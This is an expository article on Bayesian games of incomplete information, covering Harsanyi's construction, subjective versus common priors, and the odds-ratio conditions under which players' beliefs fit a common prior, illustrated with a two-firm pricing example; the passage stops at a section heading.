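# Subjective and common priors in Bayesian games: Harsanyi's framework and its consistency conditions

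## Games in which players do not know each other's payoffs or beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. Until the 1960s, game theorists nearly always assumed that every player knows all of this. In a Bayesian game, players may be unsure of one another's payoffs or beliefs, and each player assigns probabilities to whatever she does not know. The name refers to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information.

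The economist John Harsanyi developed the model and published it in three parts in 1967 and 1968. He started from John Nash's papers of the early 1950s, in which, according to the Econlib biography, every player knows the others' preferences, and asked what would change if they did not. In the first part, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), Harsanyi complained that existing theory dealt almost entirely with fully known games, although people in economic, political and military conflicts often lack important facts about the game they are playing.

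### An endless chain of guesses

Harsanyi's example is a market in which two firms compete on price, and neither has precise information about the other's costs or financial resources. Suppose Ada owns firm 1 and Ben owns firm 2, and each has a unit cost of either $4 or $8. They post their prices simultaneously, and customers buy from whoever charges less. Ada's unit cost is $4.

Ada's best price depends on Ben's. If his cost is $8, he is unlikely to price below $8, and she can take the whole market at $7.90. If his cost is $4, he can price as low as she can. So Ada needs a belief about Ben's costs. Harsanyi called this belief her first-order expectation.

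Ada cannot predict Ben's price from that belief alone, because his price also depends on what he believes about her costs. Suppose his costs are $4. If he thinks hers are $8, he will expect to win the customers at just under $8, and she could beat him by charging $7.50. If he suspects that her costs are as low as his own, he will charge much less. To predict his price, Ada therefore needs a belief about his belief about her costs, which is a second-order expectation. Ben is reasoning the same way, so the price he expects from Ada depends on what he thinks she believes about his costs. She needs a belief about that too, which is a third-order expectation, and the chain continues to higher orders.

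Ada's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the payoff functions that Ben might have. Her second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order distributions that Ben might hold, and each later order is a distribution over the distributions of the order below. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. In a game with *n* players, each of whom knows her own payoffs, a player must form *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones, so with five firms, each firm must form 4 first-order expectations and 16 second-order ones.

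Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory had made so little progress. The difficulty was partly technical, since it is not obvious how to define probabilities over probabilities over probabilities rigorously. The game theorist Robert Aumann had shown that it can be done, but Harsanyi objected that any model built directly from such sequences would still be far too cumbersome to use. He proposed replacing the whole chain with one probability distribution, from which every player's expectations would follow.

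### Incomplete and imperfect information

Ada and Ben are in a game of incomplete information, in which some players do not know part of the game itself, such as another player's payoffs or beliefs. In a game of imperfect information, everyone knows the rules but some moves are hidden. Poker is a game of complete but imperfect information, because players know the deck, the order of betting and what each hand is worth, but cannot see the cards in the other hands. In chess, nothing is hidden. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, makes the same distinction, classing uncertainty about payoffs as incomplete information and uncertainty about previous actions as imperfect information. The distinction matters because game theorists already had tools for hidden moves when Harsanyi wrote, but almost none for unknown rules.

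Harsanyi listed three things a player may not know about a game: what physical outcome a combination of strategies will produce, how much some player values the outcomes, and which strategies some player has available. He argued that all three reduce to ignorance about payoffs. The first two do because a payoff is the value to a player of the outcome that the strategies produce. The third does because an unavailable strategy can be analyzed as one that the player could use but never will, because its payoff is so bad. For example, an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has may say that it cannot tell what destruction will follow if the enemy fires half of them, or that it cannot tell whether the enemy is able to fire five hundred guns, and Harsanyi treated these as the same problem.

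Some later writers define incomplete information more strictly. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli 2023) defines it as a lack of *common knowledge* of the rules or of the players' preferences. Something is common knowledge among a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class knows that the teacher will be late but thinks nobody else does, so the fact is not yet common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud.

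The difference between the two can change what people do. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is a picnic at which two of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. At the first bell neither messy diner wipes, because each sees the other and thinks the cook may mean only the other. Each then realizes that her own face must be messy, because the other would have wiped at the first bell if she had seen only clean faces. Both wipe at the second bell. Everybody could see a messy face before the announcement, but this reasoning depends on it, because otherwise a diner who saw only clean faces would have had no reason to wipe her own.

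Ada and Ben could also know every cost in the market and still have incomplete information. Suppose each has seen a leaked copy of the other's accounts, but neither knows that the other has. Ada still has to guess what Ben believes about her costs, and she may guess wrong. Harsanyi's wording covers this case too, because he included the amount of information other players have among the things a player may not know.

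### Probability as a personal matter

When Ada gives a probability of 0.6 to Ben's having low costs, the number describes her confidence that his costs are low. Philosophers and statisticians call this a subjective (or personal) probability. It cannot easily be a frequency, such as how often a roulette wheel lands on red over thousands of spins, because Ben's firm exists only once and its costs are already determined.

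We can measure a player's subjective probability by offering her choices between bets, even when the event has no known frequency. Suppose Ada can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if Ben's costs are low and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. She knows that 50 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers the first ticket, we replace a few of the other balls with red ones and ask again. If she is indifferent between the tickets when 60 balls are red, her subjective probability that Ben's costs are low is 0.6.

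The statistician Leonard Savage developed the best-known theory based on this idea in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He assumed that a person has preferences among all sorts of gambles and that these preferences obey certain axioms of consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, he derived from these preferences alone both the person's utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome, and a unique set of probabilities. She acts as if she were maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* contrasts approaches like this, which measure belief through choice and preference, with those that look only at how beliefs relate to one another. Harsanyi also relied on choice. His paper describes a player's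 subjective distribution in terms of her own choice behaviour, and an objective distribution in terms of the long-run frequencies that an independent observer, such as an umpire, might establish. He added that it is often convenient to think of the subjective distribution as the player's personal estimate of the objective one.

Subjective probabilities face some constraints, though loose ones. Suppose Ada will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Ben's costs are low, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they are high. Someone can sell her both for $1.10, and she will collect exactly $1 either way, so she is sure to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person can avoid it by making her betting prices obey the laws of probability. On the orthodox subjective view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Bruno de Finetti, a rational person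 must do this and update by Bayes's rule when she learns something new, but she need not agree with someone who has the same evidence. If Ada gives low costs a probability of 0.6 and her accountant, looking at the same papers, gives 0.2, the difference alone does not make either of them irrational on this view.

Harsanyi assumed that each player assigns a subjective probability distribution to everything she does not know, except what depends on the players' choices of strategy, and then picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. He called this assumption the Bayesian hypothesis.

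### Types, priors and posteriors

A player's *type* is everything she privately knows and believes that matters for the game. Harsanyi represented it as a list of numbers, which he called her attribute vector or information vector, and he meant it to cover her beliefs as well as her payoffs. So if Ada's costs are $4, her type still depends on whether she has seen Ben's accounts. Every player knows her own type and is usually unsure of the others'.

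For a worked example, let each owner have just two types, low-cost and high-cost. There are then four possible pairs of types. Suppose that Ada starts with these probabilities:

| | Ben low-cost | Ben high-cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada low-cost** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Ada high-cost** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

This table is Ada's *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible states. She updates it on her own type to get the beliefs she acts on. The numbers would suit two firms that buy from the same suppliers, so that low costs at one make low costs at the other more likely. Before she takes her own type into account, Ada gives Ben a 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 chance of being low-cost.

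Now she learns that she is low-cost. The bottom row is ruled out. What remains is the top row, whose entries add up to 0.6, and Bayes's rule tells her to divide each entry by that total:

- probability that Ben is low-cost, given that Ada is low-cost = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3
- probability that Ben is high-cost, given that Ada is low-cost = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

These new probabilities are her *posterior*, which economists also call her interim belief. Her belief about Ben's costs depends on her own costs. If she had been high-cost, she would have used the bottom row, and her probability that Ben is low-cost would have been 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4.

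If Ben starts from the same table, he does the same with its columns. A low-cost Ben gives probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 4/5 to Ada's being low-cost, and a high-cost Ben gives it 0.2 / 0.5 = 2/5. Ada can calculate this too, but she does not know which Ben she faces. If she is low-cost, she thinks it 2/3 likely that he puts her chance of being low-cost at 4/5, and 1/3 likely that he puts it at 2/5. This is her second-order expectation, and it requires no new assumption. The third and all higher orders follow by the same arithmetic. The four numbers in the table therefore replace the endless chain of expectations, provided that both owners use the same four and each knows that the other does.

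Ada had only the prior before the update and knew her type after it. The *ex ante stage* is the time, real or imagined, before the players learn their types. A card game really has such a time, just before the deal, but Ada may always have known her own costs. Harsanyi called it an unrealistic assumption of his model that a player seems to exist for some period, however short, without knowing her own attributes, but he accepted it to turn the situation into a proper game.

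In a 1987 article on games of this kind, Aumann argued that the players' priors must be common knowledge, at least in the everyday sense of the phrase. If Ada were unsure of Ben's prior, the list of possible states would be incomplete, and each state should be split into several, one for each prior Ben might have. Aumann also pointed out that players can know each other's priors without sharing them. For example, Ben might start with 0.25 in every cell, so that he could learn nothing about Ada's costs from his own, and Ada might know that this is his prior. Priors that belong to each player separately are called *subjective priors*, while a single distribution shared by all players is called a *common prior*.

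On the orthodox subjective view, neither Ada's table nor Ben's is wrong. Yet economists have almost always used one table for both. Aumann found common priors, stated or implied, in the vast majority of work on markets and games in which people have different information, from auctions and insurance to bargaining. He asked why economists had accepted utilities as personal but not probabilities, when Savage had derived the two together, separately for each person. His first answer was that tastes are personal by nature, whereas it makes sense to strive for an unbiased estimate of a probability. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) also asked why most models give every player the same prior if probabilities are as personal as tastes. A further question is what a common prior requires of the beliefs that the players actually hold.

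## How Harsanyi's 1967 model turns subjective beliefs into a game

Harsanyi's 1967 model begins with a separate probability distribution for each player. A common prior comes in later, when he replaces the original situation with a second game that standard theory can handle, and this prior has to fit the players' existing beliefs. Modern summaries often start from the second game. For example, *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, describes Harsanyi's solution as a set of types for each player together with a common prior, from which the players' beliefs follow.

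Harsanyi called the original situation an I-game, for incomplete information, and labelled it G. The replacement, G∗, is a C-game, for complete information. He wanted to construct G∗ so that anyone who knew what to do in it would also know what to do in G.

### From unknown facts to unknown payoffs

Harsanyi reduces ignorance about outcomes, preferences and strategies to ignorance about payoffs, but two cases are harder to handle. In one, players may disagree about which strategies exist. Suppose Ada thinks that Ben might offer his customers credit, while Ben knows that his bank forbids it. Harsanyi includes in Ben's strategy set everything that anyone thinks Ben might be able to do, and treats this larger set as known to both owners. Ada's doubt about whether Ben can offer credit then becomes doubt about his payoff from offering it, which is very low if the bank forbids it.

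A player may also be unsure what another player has heard. Suppose the government may introduce a sales tax, and Ada does not know whether Ben has found out if it will. On Harsanyi's analysis, this matters because Ben can follow a plan such as "charge $7 if the tax is coming and $6 if it is not" only if he knows whether the tax is coming. Ada is therefore unsure which plans are available to him, and that again is uncertainty about payoffs.

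An I-game is therefore a game in which every player knows everyone's strategy set but does not, in general, know everyone's payoff function.

### One vector for each player

Harsanyi next looks at the game through the eyes of one player, whom he calls *j*. Let *j* be Ada. She writes down a formula for each firm's profit, which is price minus unit cost, times the number of customers the firm wins. She assumes that both owners know the formula. They may not know all the numbers that go into it, and she sorts these by who knows them:

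- a₀ contains the numbers that nobody knows, such as how many customers will turn up.
- a₁ contains what Ada knows and Ben may not, such as her unit cost.
- a₂ contains what Ben knows and Ada may not, such as his unit cost.

If there were a third firm, and Ada and Ben both knew a number that that firm's owner did not, the number would appear in both a₁ and a₂.

Ada treats beliefs the same way. Suppose Ben estimates her costs from one of two trade reports. She does not know which one he has read, but she knows what he would conclude from each. The report he read is then a private parameter, b₂, and the rule that converts a report into probabilities is a function both owners know, R₂. Harsanyi assumes Ada can split every player's beliefs this way, into a function all players know and parameters that may be private.

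Averaging removes the numbers in a₀. If Ada thinks 50 and 150 customers are equally likely, she can put 100 into the formula for her own profit. For Ben's profit, she uses the average Ben would calculate from his own beliefs.

For each player *i*, this leaves aᵢ and bᵢ, which Harsanyi joins into a single vector, cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ). He calls it an information vector because it lists what the player privately knows, and also an attribute vector because it describes the player herself, including her resources, tastes and main beliefs. Each possible value of cᵢ is a type.

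He writes cⁱ, with the *i* raised, for the vectors of all the players other than *i*. A player's beliefs then have the form Rᵢ(cⁱ | cᵢ), the probability that player *i* gives to the others' being of certain types when her own type is cᵢ. If costs are again the only thing that varies, Ada's picture of the market might contain these beliefs:

| Owner's own type | Ada's probability that Ben is low-cost | Ben's probability that Ada is low-cost |
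|---|---|---|
| **Low-cost** | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| **High-cost** | 1/4 | 2/5 |

These are the posteriors that Ada and Ben would get from the joint table with entries 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. In G, however, there is no joint table. The four fractions are the starting point. Harsanyi's standard form of the game is

G = {S₁, …, Sₙ; C₁, …, Cₙ; V₁, …, Vₙ; R₁, …, Rₙ}

Here Sᵢ is the set of player *i*'s strategies and Cᵢ the set of her possible types. Vᵢ gives her payoff for every combination of strategies and types, and Rᵢ gives her beliefs about the other players' types.

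Ada's expectations of every order follow from these four fractions, so the model does not have to specify the endless chain of expectations separately, and she needs no distribution over all the pairs of types. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, also start from each type's beliefs. They give each player a "belief map", which assigns to each of her types a distribution over the other players' types and any other unknown facts, and they do not assume that these distributions come from any prior.

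### Replacing the separate beliefs with a lottery

The second game keeps the strategies, the types and the payoff functions, and changes only the last item in the list:

G∗ = {S₁, …, Sₙ; C₁, …, Cₙ; V₁, …, Vₙ; R∗}

R∗, which Harsanyi called the basic probability distribution, is a single probability distribution over all combinations of types. In G∗ it is objective, like the odds of a lottery, and every player knows it. A chance move draws a type for each player, and each player sees only her own. In the Ohio State University notes, the chance move appears as an extra player called "nature". Information in G∗ is complete because everyone knows the odds and the rules, but it is imperfect because no player sees the others' draws.

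Harsanyi's version of the price-competition example has four random events. Two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each owner sees the two outcomes that concern her firm and knows the joint probabilities of all four.

Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, illustrates the idea with a die. Someone rolls it in another room, tells one gambler whether the number is odd or even, and tells a second whether it is prime. Each can then bet on a high number (4, 5 or 6) or a low one. Suppose the first gambler hears that the number is even. It must be 2, 4 or 6, so she gives a high number a chance of 2/3. She also sees a 1/3 chance that the second gambler has heard "prime". In that case he gives a high number a chance of only 1/3, since 5 is the only high prime. Otherwise he has heard "not prime" and gives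 it 2/3.

After the announcements, each gambler, like Ada and Ben, has private information and can work out what the other might believe. Statisticians already knew models like this, and William Vickrey had used one to study auctions. Gul credits Harsanyi with showing that any situation in which people have different information can be analyzed as if such announcements had just taken place. This claim is too broad if the model must contain one lottery whose odds everyone knows. Harsanyi limited the rest of Part I to I-games for which a suitable G∗ exists.

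### What makes the two games equivalent

Harsanyi calls G and G∗ *Bayes-equivalent* for player *j* if they meet three conditions:

1. Every player has the same strategies and the same possible types in both games.
2. Every player has the same payoff function in both games.
3. For every player *i*, Rᵢ(cⁱ | cᵢ) = R∗(cⁱ | cᵢ). In words, the beliefs that each type holds in G are the ones she would get in G∗ by updating R∗ on her own type.

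In the market, the third condition amounts to four equations, one for each fraction in the table of beliefs, and the joint table satisfies all of them.

In Postulate 1, Harsanyi states that if the two games are Bayes-equivalent for *j*, they are game-theoretically completely equivalent for her, and she will choose her strategy by the same rule in both. He derives this from the Bayesian hypothesis, because a player who maximises her expected payoff uses a subjective probability exactly as she would use a known objective probability of the same size.

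To see why he needs this premise, suppose Ada is low-cost, with a unit cost of $4, and expects 100 customers. She thinks Ben will charge $5.50 if he is low-cost and $9 if he is high-cost. If she charges $5.40, she wins every customer whatever Ben's cost and makes $140. If she charges $8.90, she makes $490 if Ben is high-cost and nothing if he is low-cost. She thinks the probability that Ben is high-cost is 1/3, so her expected profit from charging $8.90 is about $163. She charges $8.90 because this is more than the $140 she would make at $5.40.

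The 1/3 measures Ada's confidence in G, while in G∗ it follows from the known odds of a lottery. The calculation is the same, so a Bayesian Ada charges $8.90 in both games. Another owner might take the gamble when she knows that the odds are 1/3 but refuse it when 1/3 is only her best guess. She would charge $8.90 in G∗ and $5.40 in G, so the solution of G∗ would be wrong for her in G. Rothe notes that game theorists usually assume that players maximise subjective expected utility in Savage's sense. He studies players whom the Bayesian hypothesis excludes because they are averse to uncertainty and their beliefs do not add up as ordinary probabilities do.

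The postulate leaves open whether every I-game has a Bayes-equivalent C-game, and whether it can have more than one. Harsanyi left both questions to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, where he showed that R∗ exists only if the players' beliefs are consistent, and that it is then essentially unique. He used the name "Bayesian game" only for G∗.

### Equivalence for one player at a time

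Everything in G is one player's opinion, a point that later accounts usually leave out. Harsanyi defines the standard form for a particular player *j*, and the phrase "in player *j*'s opinion" recurs throughout the construction. The list of Ben's possible types is Ada's, the beliefs that go with each type are those she thinks he would hold, and the functions that both owners are supposed to know are those she thinks they both know.

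Ada may be wrong about Ben's beliefs. Suppose Ben thinks the two firms' costs are independent, so he gives Ada a 1/2 chance of being low-cost whatever his own costs are. He is right about Ada's beliefs and assumes that she knows his. His version of G therefore contains her 2/3 and 1/4 and his 1/2 and 1/2.

No joint table fits those numbers. Ben's beliefs require the two entries in each column to be equal, so the top and bottom rows must be identical. Ada would then give Ben the same chance of being low-cost whether her own costs were low or high, but she gives him 2/3 in one case and 1/4 in the other. So Ada can replace her version of the game with a Bayes-equivalent G∗, but Ben cannot replace his.

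Harsanyi says explicitly that equivalence for *j* does not establish equivalence for another player, *k*. Establishing it for *k* would require writing the game with the payoff functions and beliefs that *k* has in mind, then checking the conditions again. He could accept this limit because he wanted to know only how *j* would choose, and *j*'s own picture of the game is enough for that. An economist who wants to predict both firms' prices also needs Ben's picture, or has to assume it is the same as Ada's.

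### What stays subjective

The shared distribution enters at one step, when R∗ replaces R₁, …, Rₙ. Until then, the beliefs in G are subjective, and the definition of G does not require them to agree. The third condition of Bayes-equivalence restricts them, because the single distribution R∗ must reproduce every player's beliefs.

Some subjective probabilities never become part of R∗. Ada and Ben each averaged over the number of customers before the types were defined. Suppose Ada expects 100 customers and Ben expects 200, each knows what the other expects, and neither has private information about demand. Ada's payoff function then uses 100 and Ben's uses 200. R∗ covers only their costs, so the game can pass Harsanyi's test even though the owners openly disagree about demand.

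Kojevnikov and Song use a stricter definition, in which the common prior must cover both the players' types and the facts about payoffs that players are unsure of. Under this definition, the same disagreement about demand would make Ada's and Ben's beliefs inconsistent. Whether beliefs count as consistent therefore depends partly on which uncertainties the analyst has already averaged out.

Unlike the separate beliefs, R∗ also gives an unconditional probability that Ada's costs are low, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 from the joint table. Ada's R₁ gives the probability that Ben is low-cost, given her own costs. It doesn't assign a probability to her own costs being low, because she knows what they are.

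### Three stories about the lottery

Nobody drew lots to decide Ada's and Ben's costs. Harsanyi offered three ways of imagining the lottery, and each includes something untrue.

In the *random-vector model*, Ada and Ben are the players from the beginning, and a chance move then gives each of them a type. Harsanyi used this model to define G∗. It relies on an ex ante stage, when Ada is in the game but has no type yet. Harsanyi admitted that this stage was unrealistic, but he thought that assuming it did little harm as long as the players choose after seeing their own types.

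It causes more trouble when each player chooses a complete plan, such as "charge $8.90 if my costs are low and $9.50 if they are high". Harsanyi calls such a plan a normalized strategy. In the *normal form* of the game, a plan's value is its average payoff over all types, so Ada's plan is worth 0.6 times what it earns her when she is low-cost plus 0.4 times what it earns her when she is high-cost. This makes it look as though she commits to the plan before she learns her costs.

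In reality she knows her costs when she sets her price, and only her expected profit at those costs matters to her. The two ways of valuing a plan usually agree, because a plan that is best on average is also best for each type, except perhaps types with probability zero. But Harsanyi warned that some methods of solving games give strange answers when applied to the normal form. He preferred a *semi-normal form*, in which players still choose plans but value them separately for each type.

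The *prior-lottery model* moves the draw back to before the players are chosen. One population consists of people who might have owned Ada's firm, and another of people who might have owned Ben's, with every type represented in each. A lottery selects the owners as a pair, one from each population, because low costs at one firm make low costs at the other more likely. With the numbers in the joint table, it picks two low-cost owners 40% of the time.

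Harsanyi thought this model best represented how such situations really arise. He described it as a simplified version of the social process that produced the two firms, as seen by a *properly informed observer*, who has all the information that the players have in common and nothing else. An industry analyst might come close if she knew what such firms usually pay for materials but had not seen either firm's accounts. She could state R∗ and the general profit formula, but not Ada's profit at a given price, because that depends on Ada's actual costs.

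The populations may be real or imaginary. In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence, analyzing how employers judge job applicants, suggested that the probabilities in his model might be population frequencies that had settled over time. Gul comments that Harsanyi's framework allows this reading but does not require it.

The prior-lottery model does not meet the formal definition of a game, which requires the set of players to be fixed before anything happens. In this model, the first event decides who the players are. Harsanyi therefore treated it as a description of the situation rather than as a game.

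The third story, the *posterior-lottery model*, came from the German game theorist Reinhard Selten, who suggested it to Harsanyi privately. It treats every type of every player as a separate person. They all choose their strategies before a lottery picks one person to play each role. Those picked receive the payoffs their strategies produce, and everyone else receives zero. Harsanyi called this version the Selten game and labelled it G∗∗.

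### Four players instead of two

The four players in the Selten game of the market are a low-cost Ada, a high-cost Ada, a low-cost Ben and a high-cost Ben. A Selten game has one player for each type of each owner, so three types per owner would give six players. Maschler (1997), in *Games of Incomplete Information*, calls these players "agents" and the construction the agent-form game.

The drawback of this model is that it adds fictitious players, two of them in the market example. The advantage is that no player has to exist before having a type. The low-cost Ada has low costs from the start and knows this when she chooses a price. The timing of the lottery matters little. Harsanyi notes that the four players could just as well choose after the draw, provided that those selected learn nothing about their rival's type.

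Expected payoffs are smaller in the Selten game because a player may not be selected. The low-cost Ada takes part with probability 0.6, so her expected payoff falls from $163 to $98 if she charges $8.90, and from $140 to $84 if she charges $5.40. She still does better by charging $8.90. Harsanyi points out that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number does not change the outcome under most solution concepts, and that dividing them by 0.6 would restore the original figures.

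The Selten game has a further advantage, which Selten himself noticed. It can be built even when no R∗ exists. Take Ben's version of the market, which no joint table fits. The low-cost Ada still gives a probability of 2/3 to meeting the low-cost Ben and 1/3 to meeting the high-cost one. Once all four players have named their prices, her expected profit is

2/3 × (her profit against the low-cost Ben's price) + 1/3 × (her profit against the high-cost Ben's price)

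The high-cost Ada does the same calculation with weights of 1/4 and 3/4, and each Ben gives equal weight to the two Adas. Each of the four then has a payoff function, which is all that an ordinary game of complete information requires. None of them has to know how likely they are to be selected, and they do not have to agree on the odds of any lottery.

When players' beliefs are inconsistent, no single random draw of types fits all of them. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) describes this as eliminating the role of nature, the extra player who assigns the types. *Data as Commodity*, which models a market whose traders hold inconsistent beliefs, also concludes that no equivalent game can open with a chance move. Both results still allow a Selten game in which each type uses her own probabilities.

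A common prior can even be restored by changing the payoffs. Kojevnikov and Song study games with inconsistent beliefs through a "surrogate" game, which has a common prior under which the players' types are independent and which rules out nothing that any player thinks possible. They prove that the original game has a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every type does as well as she can given her own beliefs, exactly when at least one such surrogate has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

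In the market, the surrogate's prior could give each of the four pairs of types a probability of 1/4. The low-cost Ada would then meet either Ben with probability 1/2, although she believes the probability is 2/3 for the low-cost Ben and 1/3 for the high-cost Ben. Multiplying her profits against the low-cost Ben by 4/3 and her profits against the high-cost Ben by 2/3 corrects for this. The $490 she would make by charging $8.90 to a high-cost Ben's customers becomes about $327, and half of that is the $163 she expected before. Any game with finitely many types can be given a common prior in this way. Harsanyi's second condition rules out this rescaling by requiring the payoff functions in G∗ to be the same as those in G, so the players' beliefs must fit a common prior without any change to the payoffs.

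## When separate beliefs fit one common prior

Ada's and Ben's beliefs are consistent when a single joint table could have produced all of them. Formally, this is the third condition of Bayes-equivalence: there must be a distribution R∗ over the combinations of types such that

Rᵢ(cⁱ | cᵢ) = R∗(cⁱ | cᵢ)

for every player *i* and every type cᵢ she might have. Any R∗ that satisfies this condition is a common prior.

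The condition concerns only posteriors, so Ada and Ben need never have held R∗. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) describes players who did not start with a uniform prior over five states but hold the posteriors it would have given them. They behave exactly like players who did start with it. To test for consistency, we take the posteriors as given and look for a table that would produce them.

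### Two firms with two types each

Let a low-cost Ada give probability p₁ to Ben's being low-cost, and a high-cost Ada give it p₂. A low-cost Ben gives probability q₁ to Ada's being low-cost, and a high-cost Ben gives it q₂. All four numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1. The unknown table is

| | Ben low-cost | Ben high-cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada low-cost** | r₁₁ | r₁₂ |
| **Ada high-cost** | r₂₁ | r₂₂ |

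The algebra is easier with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2. When Ada learns which row she is in, she rescales its two entries but leaves their ratio alone, and Ben does the same with his column. The table therefore fits the beliefs if

- r₁₁ / r₁₂ = p₁ / (1 − p₁)
- r₂₁ / r₂₂ = p₂ / (1 − p₂)
- r₁₁ / r₂₁ = q₁ / (1 − q₁)
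- r₁₂ / r₂₂ = q₂ / (1 − q₂)

Dividing the first line by the second gives (r₁₁ × r₂₂) / (r₁₂ × r₂₁). Dividing the third by the fourth gives the same thing. So a common prior can exist only if

[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)] = [q₁/(1 − q₁)] / [q₂/(1 − q₂)]

The equation is also sufficient. We can set the bottom right cell to 1, then use the second line to find r₂₁, the fourth to find r₁₂ and the third to find r₁₁. If the equation holds, these values also satisfy the first line. Dividing every entry by the total then gives a probability distribution.

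Each side of the equation is an odds ratio. The left side is Ada's odds that Ben is low-cost when she is low-cost herself, divided by her odds that he is low-cost when she is not. The right side is the same ratio for Ben's beliefs about Ada. The two owners' beliefs are consistent only if they agree on how strongly their costs are associated.

Suppose each owner thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same cost level as she or he does. Then p₁ and q₁ are 2/3, and p₂ and q₂ are 1/3. The odds are 2 and 1/2 for both owners, both sides of the equation equal 4, and the common prior is

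| | Ben low-cost | Ben high-cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada low-cost** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Ada high-cost** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If Ben is a little more confident, so that q₁ is 3/4 and q₂ is 1/4, his odds are 3 and 1/3, and their ratio is 9. Ada's ratio is still 4, so no common prior exists.

These beliefs are similar, but no common prior fits them all, as filling in the table shows. If the bottom right cell is 9, the top right cell must be 3, because a high-cost Ben thinks a high-cost Ada three times as likely as a low-cost one. A low-cost Ada thinks a low-cost Ben twice as likely as a high-cost one, so the top left cell must be 6. A low-cost Ben thinks a low-cost Ada three times as likely as a high-cost one, so the bottom left cell must be 2. But a high-cost Ada thinks a high-cost Ben twice as likely as a low-cost one, so the bottom right cell would have to be 4, not 9.

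Beliefs that look less alike can also fit a common prior. Suppose Ada's probabilities are still 2/3 and 1/3 and the low-cost Ben's is still 3/4, but the high-cost Ben gives Ada a 3/7 chance of being low-cost. Ben's odds are now 3 and 3/4, their ratio is 4, and the table with 6/15 and 3/15 in the top row and 2/15 and 4/15 in the bottom row fits all of these beliefs. In general, three of the four probabilities can take any values strictly between 0 and 1, and the equation then fixes the fourth.

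Consistency is also easy to achieve when neither owner can infer anything about the other's costs from their own. If Ada gives Ben a 0.9 chance of being low-cost whatever her own costs are, and he gives her a 0.2 chance whatever his are, both odds ratios are 1. Multiplying the owners' probabilities gives the common prior, so the probability that both are low-cost is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Rodrigues-Neto (2009) proved in *From posteriors to priors via cycles* that a common prior exists in every two-player game of this kind, as long as the players' combined information identifies the state.

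### More types and more equations

With more types there is more to check. Suppose Ada has k₁ possible types and Ben has k₂, and every type thinks every type of the other owner possible. Each of Ada's types holds k₂ − 1 independent probabilities, because the last one has to bring the total to 1. Each of Ben's holds k₁ − 1. A joint table has only k₁k₂ − 1 independent entries. The excess is

k₁(k₂ − 1) + k₂(k₁ − 1) − (k₁k₂ − 1) = (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)

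and this is the number of equations that the beliefs must satisfy. With ten types each, it is 81.

We can find the equations by filling in the table again. The belief of Ada's first type fixes the first row, up to a common scale, and the belief of Ben's first type fixes the first column. We can then work out every other cell in two ways, along its row from Ada's beliefs or down its column from Ben's. The two answers must agree in each of these (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1) cells. Each check is an odds-ratio equation for a two-by-two block with one corner at the top left of the table. If only Ben has more than one type, the formula gives zero, because whatever Ada believes about him can serve as the prior.

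The same kind of count works for more than two players:

| Players | Types per player | Numbers in the beliefs | Numbers in a common prior | Equations to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 180 | 99 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,220 | 1,023 | 9,197 |

Types can also vary continuously. In an example by Kojevnikov and Song, two players have types that can be any real number, and neither knows the value of a quantity *s*. A player of type *t* believes that *s* and the other player's type are jointly normal with covariance 1. She believes that *s* has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the other player's type has mean *t*. Player 1 believes the variance of the other player's type is σ₁², and player 2 believes it is σ₂², where both are greater than 1.

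These beliefs are consistent only if σ₁² = σ₂². Under a common prior, the difference between the logarithms of the two players' belief densities must split into one part that depends on player 1's type and another that depends on player 2's. Its cross-derivative with respect to the two types must therefore be zero. Kojevnikov and Song calculate that it is

1/(σ₂² − 1) − 1/(σ₁² − 1)

which vanishes only when the variances are equal. This is the odds-ratio equation again, applied to infinitely small blocks of an infinitely large table.

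Equal variances are still not enough for a common prior. Each player expects the other's type to equal her own on average, whatever her own type is. With equal variances, the only weights on types that are consistent with both players' beliefs are spread evenly along the whole number line. Their total is infinite, so they do not form a probability distribution.

### Following beliefs round a cycle

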